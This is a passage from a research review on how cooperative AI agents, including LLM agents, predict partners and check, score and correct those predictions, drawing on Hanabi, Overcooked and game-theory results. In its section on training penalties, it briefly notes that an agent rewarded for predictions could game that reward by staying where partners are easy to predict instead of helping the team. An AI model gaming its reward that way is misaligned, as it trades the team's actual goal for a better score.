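| Costs of single errors only | 8.6 | 20 of 20 | 0.085 |
| Single errors and interactions | 1.5 | 13 of 20 | 0.023 |
| Blind-Spot Gate | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.021 |
| Trial with the real team | 0.3 | 4 of 20 | 0.008 |
| Trial with a 95% safety margin | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.021 |

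Counting only the harm from single errors worked worse than using accuracy, because much of the harm in Hanabi comes from pairs of errors. The gate avoided false approvals partly by being strict. It wrongly rejected 9.3 combinations per repetition, compared with 7.5 for the accuracy threshold, although fewer of its rejections were clearly mistaken.

The gate also worked on partner models that were not used to develop it. It approved about 19 of 21 uses of the trained classifiers, including 18 that clearly helped, while the accuracy threshold rejected all 21. With a model that updates its probabilities about each Hanabi player's convention, the accuracy threshold led to a false approval in 17 of 20 repetitions. The gate led to one in a single repetition, though Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted none.

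The gate's main advantage is that it needs few games with the new partner model. With data from ten Hanabi games, the average loss was 0.034 for the gate and 0.053 for a trial with the real team. The losses were equal at about 40 games, and the trial's loss was lower from 80 games on. A team that can run a long trial should therefore do so, preferably with a safety margin, if mistakes during the trial do little damage.

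The gate has several limits:

- It counts errors singly and in pairs, so it becomes unreliable when many beliefs are wrong together. In task assignment, Claude Haiku 4.5 made about eight errors per episode, and the gate rejected it at the lowest cost setting, where it helped. Above about four errors per episode, Beaumaster and Schrater suggest a direct trial.
- It needs a simulator in which researchers can set the agents' beliefs, and for the error counts they must know the true ones.
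- It assumes that errors are no more common in situations where they cost more. A partner model that fails mostly in emergencies would look safer than it is.
- Its result is an estimate and doesn't guarantee that acting will help.

The tests so far have used controlled tasks and one family of prompts. Beaumaster and Schrater registered 73 predictions in advance across these tests, of which 48 held and 21 failed.

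### Waiting for evidence about a partner

A team can act on a partner model in some cases and not in others. In Hanabi, Beaumaster and Schrater also tried a rule under which a player defers hints that depend on a convention until a partner's behaviour has provided some evidence about which one they follow. Until then, the player gives that partner hints that are safe under both conventions.

In all 30 test settings, deferring beat both ignoring all beliefs and acting on every belief, and it achieved at least 30% of the possible improvement. After a single round of observation, acting on every belief did worse than ignoring them all, with results between −0.18 and −0.74, while deferring still gained at least 0.30. The rule works well here partly because the fallback is good. Waiting would hurt performance more if unobserved partners had nothing useful to do in the meantime.

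### Accidental errors and deliberate deception

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, suggest that a predictor's faults matter less in more cooperative games, because the other player has less reason to deceive. Beaumaster and Schrater regard their own accuracy thresholds as evidence against this when a wrong action carries a large penalty.

However, the two claims concern different harms. Damer and Gini studied players who exploit an agent's response to a wrong prediction, and they made the remark in passing without testing it. A partner with the same goal has no reason to exploit the agent, but the two can still collide at a doorway, and the break-even formula measures that kind of harm.

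Damer and Gini's own method rests on the same kind of calculation. In one example, a variant of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, an agent predicts that the other player will choose rock. Relying fully on the prediction earns the agent 1.5 if it is right and −0.5 if the other player instead makes the best reply to the agent's strategy. A mixture of two moves earns 0.7 in either case. Relying fully on the prediction therefore earns 0.8 more or 1.2 less than the mixture, so it is better on average only if the prediction is right with a probability above 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. Their agent switches between the two strategies at a weight of 0.6.

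Their agent can also partially trust a prediction by limiting how far its worst possible result may fall below the amount it can guarantee itself. Guarding against the worst case is probably usually too cautious in a cooperative team, since partners cause it only by accident. It makes more sense when one error could end the task, as when a Hanabi team has one life left.

### The planning method also matters

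How much harm a misprediction does depends partly on how the agent plans. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, compared two planning methods in a war game where two armies move between connected points on a map. The players are enemies, so the results apply to partners only to the extent that the planning problem is similar.

An *evolutionary planner* starts with a sequence of up to four actions and improves it through random changes. *Monte Carlo tree search* explores a branching tree of possible moves, spending most of its effort on the next action. In one test, the enemy attacked only if it had a ten-to-one advantage. The evolutionary planner did better with a model of the enemy if the model put the required advantage at nine or ten to one, but worse if the model expected attacks at lower odds. Tree search did better with any of the models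 than without one.

In a tournament against varied enemies, the evolutionary planner won an average of 57.0% of its games without a model, and 51.1% to 53.9% with one of five fixed models. Tree search also did slightly better without a fixed model, winning 53.4% compared with 51.3% to 51.9%. It did best, at 54.5%, when it used its own search method to plan the enemy's moves.

"No model" here means assuming that the enemy makes no new moves, which is also a wrong prediction. This assumption may have done less harm than the wrong models because it didn't lead the planner to rely on particular enemy moves. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary planner did worse because it relied on predictions further ahead. When they shortened its plans to a single action, some wrong models no longer made it significantly worse than having no model, but others still did. Planning length therefore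 explains only part of the difference, and the rest is unexplained.

### Predicting a partner without using the prediction

The break-even calculation assumes that an agent acts on its prediction, but the coding agents in the software tasks often stated their partner's plan correctly and then ignored it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most tests of theory of mind miss this problem because they measure only whether an agent can predict what another agent will do (*literal* theory of mind), not whether it chooses its own actions well in response (*functional* theory of mind).

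In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a player who always made the same move. A win scored 1 point and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B predicted the move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it still scored 0.97 points per round below the best possible. Choosing at random would have scored 1 point below, and playing the best response to its own predictions only 0.05 below.

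The result was similar in a game where both players gain by choosing the same option. Mixtral 8x7B correctly predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices, but scored 2.06 points per round less than the best possible play. If it had acted on its predictions, the gap would have been 0.22 points.

A model can also act better than its stated predictions suggest. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played rock-paper-scissors almost perfectly against an opponent that always made the same move, but predicted that move only 64% of the time.

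Beaumaster and Schrater's results are limited evidence about LLM agents, because their language models supplied only beliefs and a separate decision procedure acted on them. An LLM that acts on its own predictions could exceed the break-even accuracy and still choose badly, so its actions need testing too.

Riemer and colleagues tested models that are now old, but newer models have related problems. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents in a simulated home where each agent knows different facts and can send only a few messages. In half of the tasks, agents also have private goals. After each run, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew.

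On the hard tasks, the seven models tested answered 45.0% of the questions correctly on average, but their average success rate in a single attempt was only about 5%. None completed any task in all three attempts, which is a stricter measure. The hard tasks were also generated mostly from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

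In one failed run, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had run out of messages and put the object on the wrong one. Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of 40 sampled failures to problems of this kind, including requests that a partner act in a room it couldn't enter.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the gap between predicting and acting. Models may lack the ability, may not use it unless a prompt calls for it, or may represent a partner's beliefs without using them to choose actions. It finds some support for the second explanation, since asking a model to predict its partner's behavior before acting can improve its choices.

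However, a missing prompt can't fully explain the older models' results. When Riemer and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move in the game of matching choices, the model still lost 1.34 points per round. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs or the partner's strategy lost 0.21 points per round.

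## Checking predictions against what partners do

A break-even test helps a team decide whether to act on a partner model. Once an agent is acting on one, it can compare each prediction with what the partner then does and decide whether to keep its plan. This comparison is called *prediction verification*.

### The procedure

1. Before acting, the agent records what it expects its partner to do.
2. It acts, and observes what the partner does.
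3. If the two differ, it decides whether the difference matters.
4. It keeps its plan, repairs part of it, or makes a new one.

Suppose two agents are cooking soup. One is going to fetch a plate for the soup in the first pot and expects its partner to put an onion in the second.

| What the partner does | Effect on the agent's plan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the onion by a longer route | None | Keep the plan |
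| Stands in the agent's way | The plate is still useful, but the path is blocked | Repair: take another route |
| Picks up a plate for the same soup | A second plate is useless | Replan: fetch the onion instead |

The partner's longer route is a misprediction too, but a harmless one, because the agent would have fetched the plate anyway.

The first step matters because language models can overlook an observation that contradicts what they expected, even though they have seen it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, examined 100 such cases in a text-based household simulator. In a typical case, an agent sees a knife on the table and goes on looking for a knife. To measure what the agents believed, the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the history and compared the model's scores for the two answers. Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way.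 After acting, but before seeing the result, they held a strong but wrong belief, and the observation barely changed it. When the researchers added a correct description of the scene, the agents succeeded more often.

Their remedy is to have the agent write down the result it expects, compare this with what it observes, and then rewrite its belief. With DeepSeek V3.2, this agent succeeded in 49.8% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for an agent told to reflect several times, and used slightly fewer tokens. However, the model's input already contains the new observation when it writes down its expectation, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. Recording the expectation before the agent acts would rule this out.

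For each hypothesis, the household robot in *Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) stores in advance an action that would test it and what the robot should observe if the hypothesis is true. In half of the 240 simulated episodes, something else also moves objects, such as an unseen helper or a housemate with a hidden habit. In those episodes, the robot needed 44.1 rounds with the recorded expectations and 49.0 without them. Over all episodes, it averaged 61.4 rounds with them and 61.2 without, so they added about five rounds in the other half. Recording expectations seems to have helped only when somebody else was acting in the home.

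### ProAgent

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, built an early LLM system that checks predictions of a partner. It plays *Overcooked* without exchanging messages, and works as follows:

1. A program describes the state of the kitchen in words, including what each player is holding and what is in the pot.
2. The *planner*, a language model, analyses the scene, predicts what the partner intends to do, and chooses a skill for the agent, such as fetching an onion.
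3. The *Verificator* checks whether the agent can carry out this skill now. If it can't, the language model goes through the skill's preconditions to find out why, and the planner chooses again.
4. A *controller* turns the skill into individual moves and finds another path if the partner is in the way.
5. The *memory* stores the rules of the game along with past scenes, analyses, predictions and skills. Usually, only the most recent entries go into the next prompt.
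6. Once the partner has acted, *belief correction* compares the stored prediction with the partner's action.

If a partner's action differs from the prediction, ProAgent can correct its memory in two ways. Suppose it predicted that its partner, Bob, would pick up a dish, but Bob picked up an onion. It can replace "dish" with "onion", or it can keep "dish" and mark it as wrong, so that the language model can look for the reason and avoid similar mistakes. Replacement gives a shorter record but removes the evidence that the model misjudged Bob. Neither method gives less weight to the source of a wrong prediction next time, as an error penalty would.

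The prediction about Bob comes from a diagram in the version published in 2024. In that diagram, ProAgent plans to pick up an onion. Since a soup can take three onions, this plan still makes sense after Bob picks one up, but ProAgent has no separate step for recognising that it does. The correction goes into ProAgent's memory and can affect the plan only when the planner next runs.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five kinds of agent trained specifically for *Overcooked* by playing either with copies of themselves or with a varied population of partners. They paired the agents in both starting positions on five kitchen layouts and ran five episodes per pair. The table compares ProAgent's average rewards with those of the best of the five trained agents.

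| Layout | ProAgent as player 0 | Best trained agent as player 0 | ProAgent as player 1 | Best trained agent as player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 | 196.3 | 194.2 | 196.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 | 201.3 | 229.8 | 184.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 | 168.8 | 183.0 | 159.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 | 44.7 | 31.0 | 61.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 126.3 | 95.5 | 128.5 | 100.8 |

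ProAgent came first in eight of the ten comparisons. It also did better than the trained agents on four of the five layouts when its partner was a program that imitates human players.

However, these scores are not evidence for belief correction. According to the published version, the prompt in the main experiments called for an analysis of the scene but not a prediction of the partner's intention, so there was no stated prediction to correct. The memory supplied only the latest step.

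A smaller test in Cramped Room varied the prompt. ProAgent scored 100 when it chose a skill directly, 184 when it analysed the scene first, and 204 when it also predicted its partner's intention. The last gain equals one extra soup. Predicting the partner may therefore help, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues report no comparison with and without belief correction, or between the two forms of correction.

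### Checking the partner and checking one's own plan

The Verificator had a much clearer effect. Without it, ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. But the Verificator checks the agent's own plan. For example, it can establish that an agent holding an onion can't pick up a dish, which requires no prediction of the partner. A plan can pass this check and still fail because the partner does something unexpected.

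In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) separated two similar steps in *Hanabi*. In one, the language model interprets its partner's actions. In the other, called verification, it checks whether its chosen move would cause a fatal error. The table shows average scores, out of 25, for pairs of GPT-4-turbo agents.

| Steps included | Score |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the partner and verifying the move | 13.33 |
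| Verifying the move only | 10.33 |
| Neither | 4.33 |

Without verifying actions or interpreting the partner, the pair lost all three lives before the end of every game. Adding verification raised the score by 6 points, and adding interpretation raised it by another 3. These gains may depend on the order in which the steps were added, since Agashe and colleagues didn't test interpretation without verification.

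Neither step verifies a prediction in the sense used here, because the agent interprets a partner's hint after receiving it, without having recorded what it expected. An agent that recorded its expectations could notice, for example, that its partner hadn't played a card the agent had just hinted at, and conclude that the partner had misunderstood the hint.

### Feedback that arrives too late

An agent can check its own move before making it, but it can check its prediction of a partner's action only after the partner has acted. In *Hanabi*, the team may already have lost a life by then.

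Checking a prediction against what the partner did is therefore more useful when more similar decisions are still to come. Suppose a robot meets the same partner at the doorway ten times. The partner always goes, but the robot starts out certain that the partner will wait. If the robot never checks its prediction, they collide every time and the team gets −200. If it corrects its prediction after the first collision, the team gets −20 once and 10 nine times, or 70 in total. If they meet only once, the team gets −20 whether or not the robot checks.

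In one of Li and colleagues' episodes, the robot had to divide eight foods between two counters. It put a probability of 0.95 on a wrong rule, placed all eight foods, and expected the task to end. When it didn't, the robot came up with another rule, swapped a cookie and some fried chicken, and finished after 24 rounds. All four comparison methods ran out of time at 200 rounds. The robot could recover because it could move the food again. Li and colleagues also found that the robot was overconfident about open-ended rules and committed too early to actions it couldn't undo, such as declaring a task complete.

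When a mistake can't be undone, an agent needs to guard against it before acting. It can choose the safe option, as the robot does when it waits at the doorway, or first take a small action that would reveal what its partner is doing. The coding pairs in CooperBench had little chance to do this, because neither agent could see the other's code until both had finished. Checking promises while the work is under way would give such agents earlier feedback.

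### Deciding whether a difference matters

ProAgent doesn't interrupt a skill simply because its partner has changed course. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent that does. It estimates which skill its partner is carrying out, using a Bayesian update, and interrupts its own skill only if all of the following hold:

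- The partner's recent actions would be very unlikely if the estimate were right.
- The estimate has stayed the same over several updates and has a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill and hasn't interrupted one in the last few steps.

The agent makes this comparison before updating its estimate. If it updated first, the new estimate might already explain the partner's behaviour, and the contradiction would disappear.

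Goel and colleagues compared the agent with a version of ProAgent that had no belief correction, using a version of *Overcooked* in which players make burritos. On the Open layout, the two agents identified the partner's skill with similar accuracy (79% and 78%). But even when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued a skill that didn't fit the partner's in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. ProAgent also didn't benefit from a newer language model, scoring an average of 402 with GPT-4o and 383 with GPT-5.2 across the Open and Ring layouts.

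An agent can also know where its partner is and still duplicate the partner's work, and checking its prediction would not reveal the mistake. In one failure log from *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent correctly believed its partner was in the office and then went there too.

To test whether interruptions help, Goel and colleagues gave an agent the same information about its partner as the full agent had, but didn't let it interrupt a skill. In one setting on the Open layout, it scored 1,190, compared with 1,533 for the full agent. The size of this gain is uncertain because the full agent interrupted itself only twice per 2,400-step episode, and scores varied between runs by more than the difference.

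They also tried simpler rules for when to replan. These are the results in the same setting:

| When the agent replans | Score | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts its estimate | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
| When a second language model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |
| When the partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |

The contradiction rule saves a lot of computation, but it doesn't reliably give higher scores. In another setting, replanning every ten steps scored 515, while the contradiction rule scored 337. One possible reason is that the rule detects surprising behaviour, which doesn't necessarily make the current plan worse. The agent also can't recognise a bad plan if its estimate of the partner was never confident enough for the partner's actions to contradict it.

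### When both agents keep replanning

Frequent replanning has another disadvantage when partners also make predictions. Each time an agent changes its plan, its partner's prediction may become wrong. The partner then replans too, and the agent has to respond to the new plan.

The A/B game is an extreme case, where two agents of order 0 need to choose differently but can keep switching at the same time. If each agent instead switches independently with probability r after a failed round, the chance that exactly one switches, which solves the problem, is 2r(1 − r). This chance is 0 if both always switch, 18% if each switches 90% of the time, and 50% if each switches half the time. Responding less readily to a failure can therefore help the pair recover faster, as can a rule for which agent should switch.

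The scores in the table above don't measure how serious this problem is. The partners in Goel and colleagues' tests were trained policies that stayed fixed throughout, so they had no stated prediction of the agent to revise when it changed its plan. The tests also didn't include people, who might find an agent that replans 169 times hard to follow.

### Actions that fit several intentions

An agent's belief about its partner can be wrong even when the partner's action matches the prediction. Bob might pick up an onion to start a soup in either of two pots. If ProAgent predicts that he will pick up an onion for the first pot, his action matches the prediction even if he plans to use the second. Replacing a wrong prediction with the observed action has the same weakness, because the memory then records Bob's action but not his reason for it.

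Goel and colleagues deal with this partly by giving ambiguous actions less weight. Putting an object down or passing it on can be part of many skills, so these actions count for only 35% as much as others when the agent estimates its partner's skill. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) predicts what a person would do under each possible goal and compares each prediction with what the person has done so far. An action that fits every goal equally well gives the robot no reason to favor any of them.

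An agent can also choose actions that test competing explanations of its partner's behavior. In one of Li and colleagues' episodes, a robot has to work out when a housemate brings items to a table. It considers four explanations: the housemate acts at regular intervals, or after the robot puts something down, opens a container or enters a room. The robot puts an item on the table and waits. Nothing happens, so it rejects the explanation that the housemate acts after it puts something down. It then opens a cupboard and a refrigerator, returns to the table and finds two new items there. Later it opens another cupboard to get more help. It finishes in 31 rounds, while the other methods take between 38 and 92.

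The robot could run such tests because waiting had little downside and the housemate followed a fixed rule. A partner that is also trying to interpret the robot might respond to the test itself, for instance by waiting too.

Messages can be ambiguous as well. In another of the failure logs from 2025, Alice tells her partner that she will continue exploring the office and take objects to the bed. The language model records that Alice believes the bed is in the office. If an agent later checks its predictions against this record, it will compare them with something Alice never said.

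### Good results from wrong beliefs

An agent that checks only whether its plan succeeded will miss errors that didn't affect the result. ProAgent could keep predicting that Bob will fetch dishes while both of them fetch onions, and the soup would still get made. ProAgent would notice the error only when the soup was ready and nobody had brought a dish.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured how often such errors survive. They studied facts that agents share, not predictions of partners, but the problem is the same. In their tests, several agents answer a question about a patient or a disaster. Each has some private information, and all of them see a shared summary. One agent's information is misleading, and so are some facts in the summary. The researchers measured three results and averaged them over 21 combinations of model and setting:

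- The agents answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time.
- Their score for restoring the shared facts, by keeping true ones and removing false ones, was 43.1%.
- They identified the agent with misleading information 14.3% of the time.

Stronger models were still better at answering questions than at identifying the misleading agent. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5 answered 86.2% correctly but identified that agent only 10.9% of the time.

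The agents often answered correctly because the question didn't depend on the false facts. Such facts appeared in 61% to 72% of explanations for wrong answers, but in 14% to 19% of those for correct ones. Wan and colleagues then took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but false facts remained, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis, treatment and next steps. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts. Some of these differences may have arisen by chance, since a language model can write different plans from the same facts.

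In the proposed remedy, the agents first look for conflicts in their private information, then remove shared facts that the trusted sources don't support, and only then answer the question. Compared with ordinary collaboration, this raised the score for restoring the shared facts by an average of 83% and the share of correct answers by an average of 18%. In ordinary collaboration, false shared facts did more harm if the agents saw them before rather than after discussing their private information.

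## Penalising wrong predictions

An *error penalty*, which ProAgent lacks, assigns each wrong prediction a number called a loss. While working, an agent can add up the losses of each partner model to decide which one to trust. Developers can also use losses in training to change the model itself.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a robot gives probability p to its partner waiting. There are three common ways to score this:

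- 0/1 loss is 0 if the partner takes the action the robot thought more likely, and 1 otherwise.
- Squared error, also called the Brier score, is (1 − p)² if the partner waits and p² if it goes.
- Log loss is −ln p if the partner waits and −ln(1 − p) if it goes.

| Probability given to waiting | Partner's action | 0/1 loss | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Waits | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
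| 0.6 | Goes | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | Waits | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | Goes | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | Goes | 1 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Squared error never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends log loss when confident errors are the main danger.

Squared error and log loss are also *strictly proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that under such a rule, a forecaster minimises its expected loss only by reporting the probability it believes. If the partner waits 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21 and an expected log loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 and 0.76. The expected 0/1 loss is 0.3 for both reports, even though a robot at the doorway should wait if the probability is 0.7 and go if it is 0.9.

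### Scoring hypotheses about how a partner reasons

The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues built for partners of different orders has three hypotheses: that its partner reasons at order 0, 1 or 2. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It works out what a partner of each order would do.
2. It picks one of these three candidates as its prediction.
3. It plays the best response to that prediction.
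4. It observes the partner's action and charges a loss of 1 to every hypothesis that was wrong, including those it didn't follow.

Step 2 has two versions. In *Follow-the-Leader*, the agent follows the hypothesis with the lowest total loss. In *Hedge*, every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and each error multiplies its weight by e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. The agent then draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight. Mu and colleagues set η to 1, so each error cuts a weight to about 37% of its previous value.

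If one hypothesis is always right and the other two are always wrong, the right one has probability 1/(1 + 2e^(−n)) after n rounds. This rises from 0.33 at the start to 0.58, 0.79 and 0.91 after one, two and three rounds. Follow-the-Leader would settle on the right hypothesis after one round. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that Follow-the-Leader is Hedge with an infinite learning rate.

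The table shows results with fixed-order partners and with a copy of the adaptive agent, averaged over the two player positions. The A/B game is the version in which agents remember only the last choice.

| Partner | A/B game, Leader (points of 75) | A/B game, Hedge (points of 75) | Grid 2, Leader (steps) | Grid 2, Hedge (steps) | Overcooked, Leader (steps) | Overcooked, Hedge (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
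| Order 0 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Order 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 52.0 | 55.4 |
| Order 2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| A copy | 0 | 68.2 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

With fixed partners, both versions did almost as well as an agent of the right order. The scores in the A/B game follow closely from the algorithm. After a failed round, partners of orders 0 and 2 switch and a partner of order 1 stays. With an order-1 partner, Hedge therefore has one right hypothesis and two wrong ones, and picks a wrong one with probability 0.67, then 0.42, then 0.21. The pair keeps succeeding after its first success, so it should fail about once on average and score 69.9. Follow-the-Leader starts with a three-way tie. If it breaks ties in favour of the lowest order, it fails exactly once with an order-1 partner and never with the others, which gives the scores in the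 table.

Penalties can separate hypotheses only when their predictions differ. In two *Overcooked* runs that Mu and colleagues describe, the weights didn't change until step 5, when both agents approached the pot. An order-0 partner tried to enter the same square as the agent, while an order-1 partner held back.

A hypothesis can also have a low total loss and still be false. The adaptive agent usually classified a simple planning program and a conventionally trained agent as order 0, although neither was built to reason in orders. When Mu and colleagues paired different types of agent in *Overcooked*, the adaptive agents took 48 to 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for the fixed-order agents and 49 for the conventionally trained agent.

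Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, tested the method with a much smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, on three other *Overcooked* layouts. The method raised the average score from 94.7 to 98.9, but slightly lowered the score on one layout.

### When both agents adapt

Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 in the A/B game. With the same rule for ties, this is what happens after both have chosen A:

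1. Both follow the order-0 hypothesis, expect their partner to switch to B, and stay with A. They fail, and orders 0 and 2 are each charged a loss.
2. Order 1 now has the lowest total, so both expect their partner to stay with A, and both switch to B. They fail again, and order 1 is charged a loss.
3. All three hypotheses are tied again, and the cycle starts over from B.

Each agent mispredicts its partner in all 15 rounds, although no hypothesis is wrong in more than eight of them.

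Hedge escapes because the agents draw their hypotheses separately and sometimes draw different ones. From the update rule, two Hedge agents should score about 68.6, close to the measured 68.2. But two agents that decided whether to switch by tossing a coin after each failure would fail once on average and score 70. So in this game, Hedge does well with a copy because it is random, and its estimates of the partner's order don't help. In *Overcooked*, where the agents have more ways to stop acting identically, both versions did about equally well with a copy.

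### Why low regret doesn't guarantee coordination

Mu and colleagues chose these methods partly because both come with guarantees about *regret*, which is the agent's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. For Hedge with K hypotheses and T rounds, de Rooij and colleagues give the bound

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

With three hypotheses, 15 rounds and a learning rate of η = 1, Hedge should make at most about three more errors than the best hypothesis. Over 1,000 rounds, the limit is 126 extra errors at the same learning rate and 23 at the best one, about 0.09.

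Follow-the-Leader has no such protection in the worst case. Its regret is limited by how often the lead changes, and the lead rarely changes if one hypothesis is steadily better than the rest. But de Rooij and colleagues give an example where two hypotheses take turns being wrong, and Follow-the-Leader's regret grows to about T/2. Two copies of Follow-the-Leader playing the A/B game create this sequence for each other. Each copy makes 15 errors while the best hypothesis makes seven, so each has a regret of eight.

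Low regret may not help if the best hypothesis predicts poorly. An agent with no regret in that game would still have mispredicted its partner seven times. Regret also treats the partner's actions as fixed, although the partner might have acted differently if the agent had.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, illustrate this with a repeated game. Alice chooses 1 or 2, and Bob chooses 1, 2 or a safe option. They get 2 points if they choose the same number, 0 if they choose different ones, and 1 if Bob plays safe. Bob starts with one of the numbers, but if Alice ever chooses the other, he plays safe forever. If she guesses wrong in the first round, her later choices don't affect the score, so her average regret falls towards zero. But if she had chosen Bob's number from the start, they would have kept getting 2 points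 a round instead of 1.

Loftin and Oliehoek call a measure that includes Bob's reactions *adaptive regret*, and prove that no learning method can keep it at zero with every adaptive partner. This holds even if the partner is forgiving, meaning that any action Alice sticks to will eventually earn the same average whatever happened before. Bob can keep extending the time she must stick to an action before his behaviour settles, so she never learns what that action would eventually earn. With payoffs between 0 and 1, some partner can make her lose nearly 0.06 points per round when there are three actions to match, and nearly 0.32 when there are ten. But Loftin and Oliehoek choose Bob's strategy in the proof specifically to defeat Alice's method, and a partner that adapts sensibly towards a shared goal may be much easier to learn.

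Agents can also fail when they have accurate estimates of their partners' long-run action frequencies. In *fictitious play*, each agent counts its partner's past actions and plays the best response to those frequencies. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) describes a game with a shared reward in which two such agents fail in every round after an initial failure. Their frequencies still approach an equilibrium, so each agent has a good estimate of how often its partner takes each action, but not of when.

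Randomness can help here too. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) reports that agents using fictitious play eventually coordinate in simple cooperative games if they choose randomly between equally good responses. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, instead define a form of regret that accounts for other players' reactions and find that minimising it can lead to more cooperative play. Their guarantees require limits on how strongly players react to events far in the past, among other conditions.

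### Scoring hypotheses written in words

The adaptive agent can choose only from hypotheses that its designers supplied. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had a language model write its own, such as that another player always plays rock. The agent uses each of its leading hypotheses to predict what the other player will do next. It then sets r to 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and updates the hypothesis's value V:

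V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V).

When V reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and plans around it until V falls below 0.7. If no hypothesis is validated, it uses the one it wrote most recently. It also shows the highest-valued hypotheses to the language model, which can refine them.

If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One error then cuts it to 0.23. Because V can't exceed 1, an error leaves even a hypothesis with a perfect record at 0.40 or less, so a single error always ends validation. The rule suits partners that change strategy, since old results soon lose their influence, but it is less suited to erratic partners. A hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average value of only 0.6, so the agent will often drop it for a newer, less tested one.

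Cross and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4 in four game environments covering 30 scenarios. Two environments were versions of rock-paper-scissors and one was a prisoner's dilemma. The fourth, a divided kitchen where two players make tomato soup, was the only one with a shared goal. The partner there ranged from skilled to entirely unresponsive. The agent outperformed every comparison agent in every kitchen scenario, especially when its partner was useful.

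Cross and colleagues tested the agent's components only in two-player rock-paper-scissors, so the kitchen results don't show how much the scoring contributed. In rock-paper-scissors, scoring hypotheses improved results. Keeping even a few old hypotheses helped considerably, but keeping more than three added little further benefit. Rewards were near zero or negative while the agent gathered evidence, and consistently high after it validated a hypothesis. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* adds that these tests did not vary what the agent could see of the other players. They therefore can't show whether a better view of a partner would make the predictions unnecessary.

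### Penalties during training

The methods so far choose between hypotheses without changing the model that makes the predictions. In training, developers can use prediction errors to change the model itself, usually by minimising

task loss + λ × prediction loss,

where λ sets how much the predictions count. They could instead subtract the prediction loss from the agent's reward, but this creates a different incentive. An agent could then raise its reward by staying where its partners are easy to predict, even if the team needs it elsewhere. An early model in *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control* (2019) avoids this problem. Its reward for right predictions and penalty for wrong ones train only the part that predicts, while a separate part chooses the best response.

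In Sivakumaran and colleagues' method, the prediction loss is the only training signal. Two copies of Qwen3-8B work together. One writes out its reasoning, which the training procedure condenses into ten vectors taken from the model's internal state. The other learns to produce ten matching vectors from its own observations, then uses them when choosing its action. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors.

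| Method | Average *Overcooked* score | Accuracy in predicting the partner's next action |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 94.7 | 55.3% |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 61.3% |
| Training to match the ten vectors | 106.7 | 64.0% |
| Access to the partner's real next action and intention | 117.7 | – |

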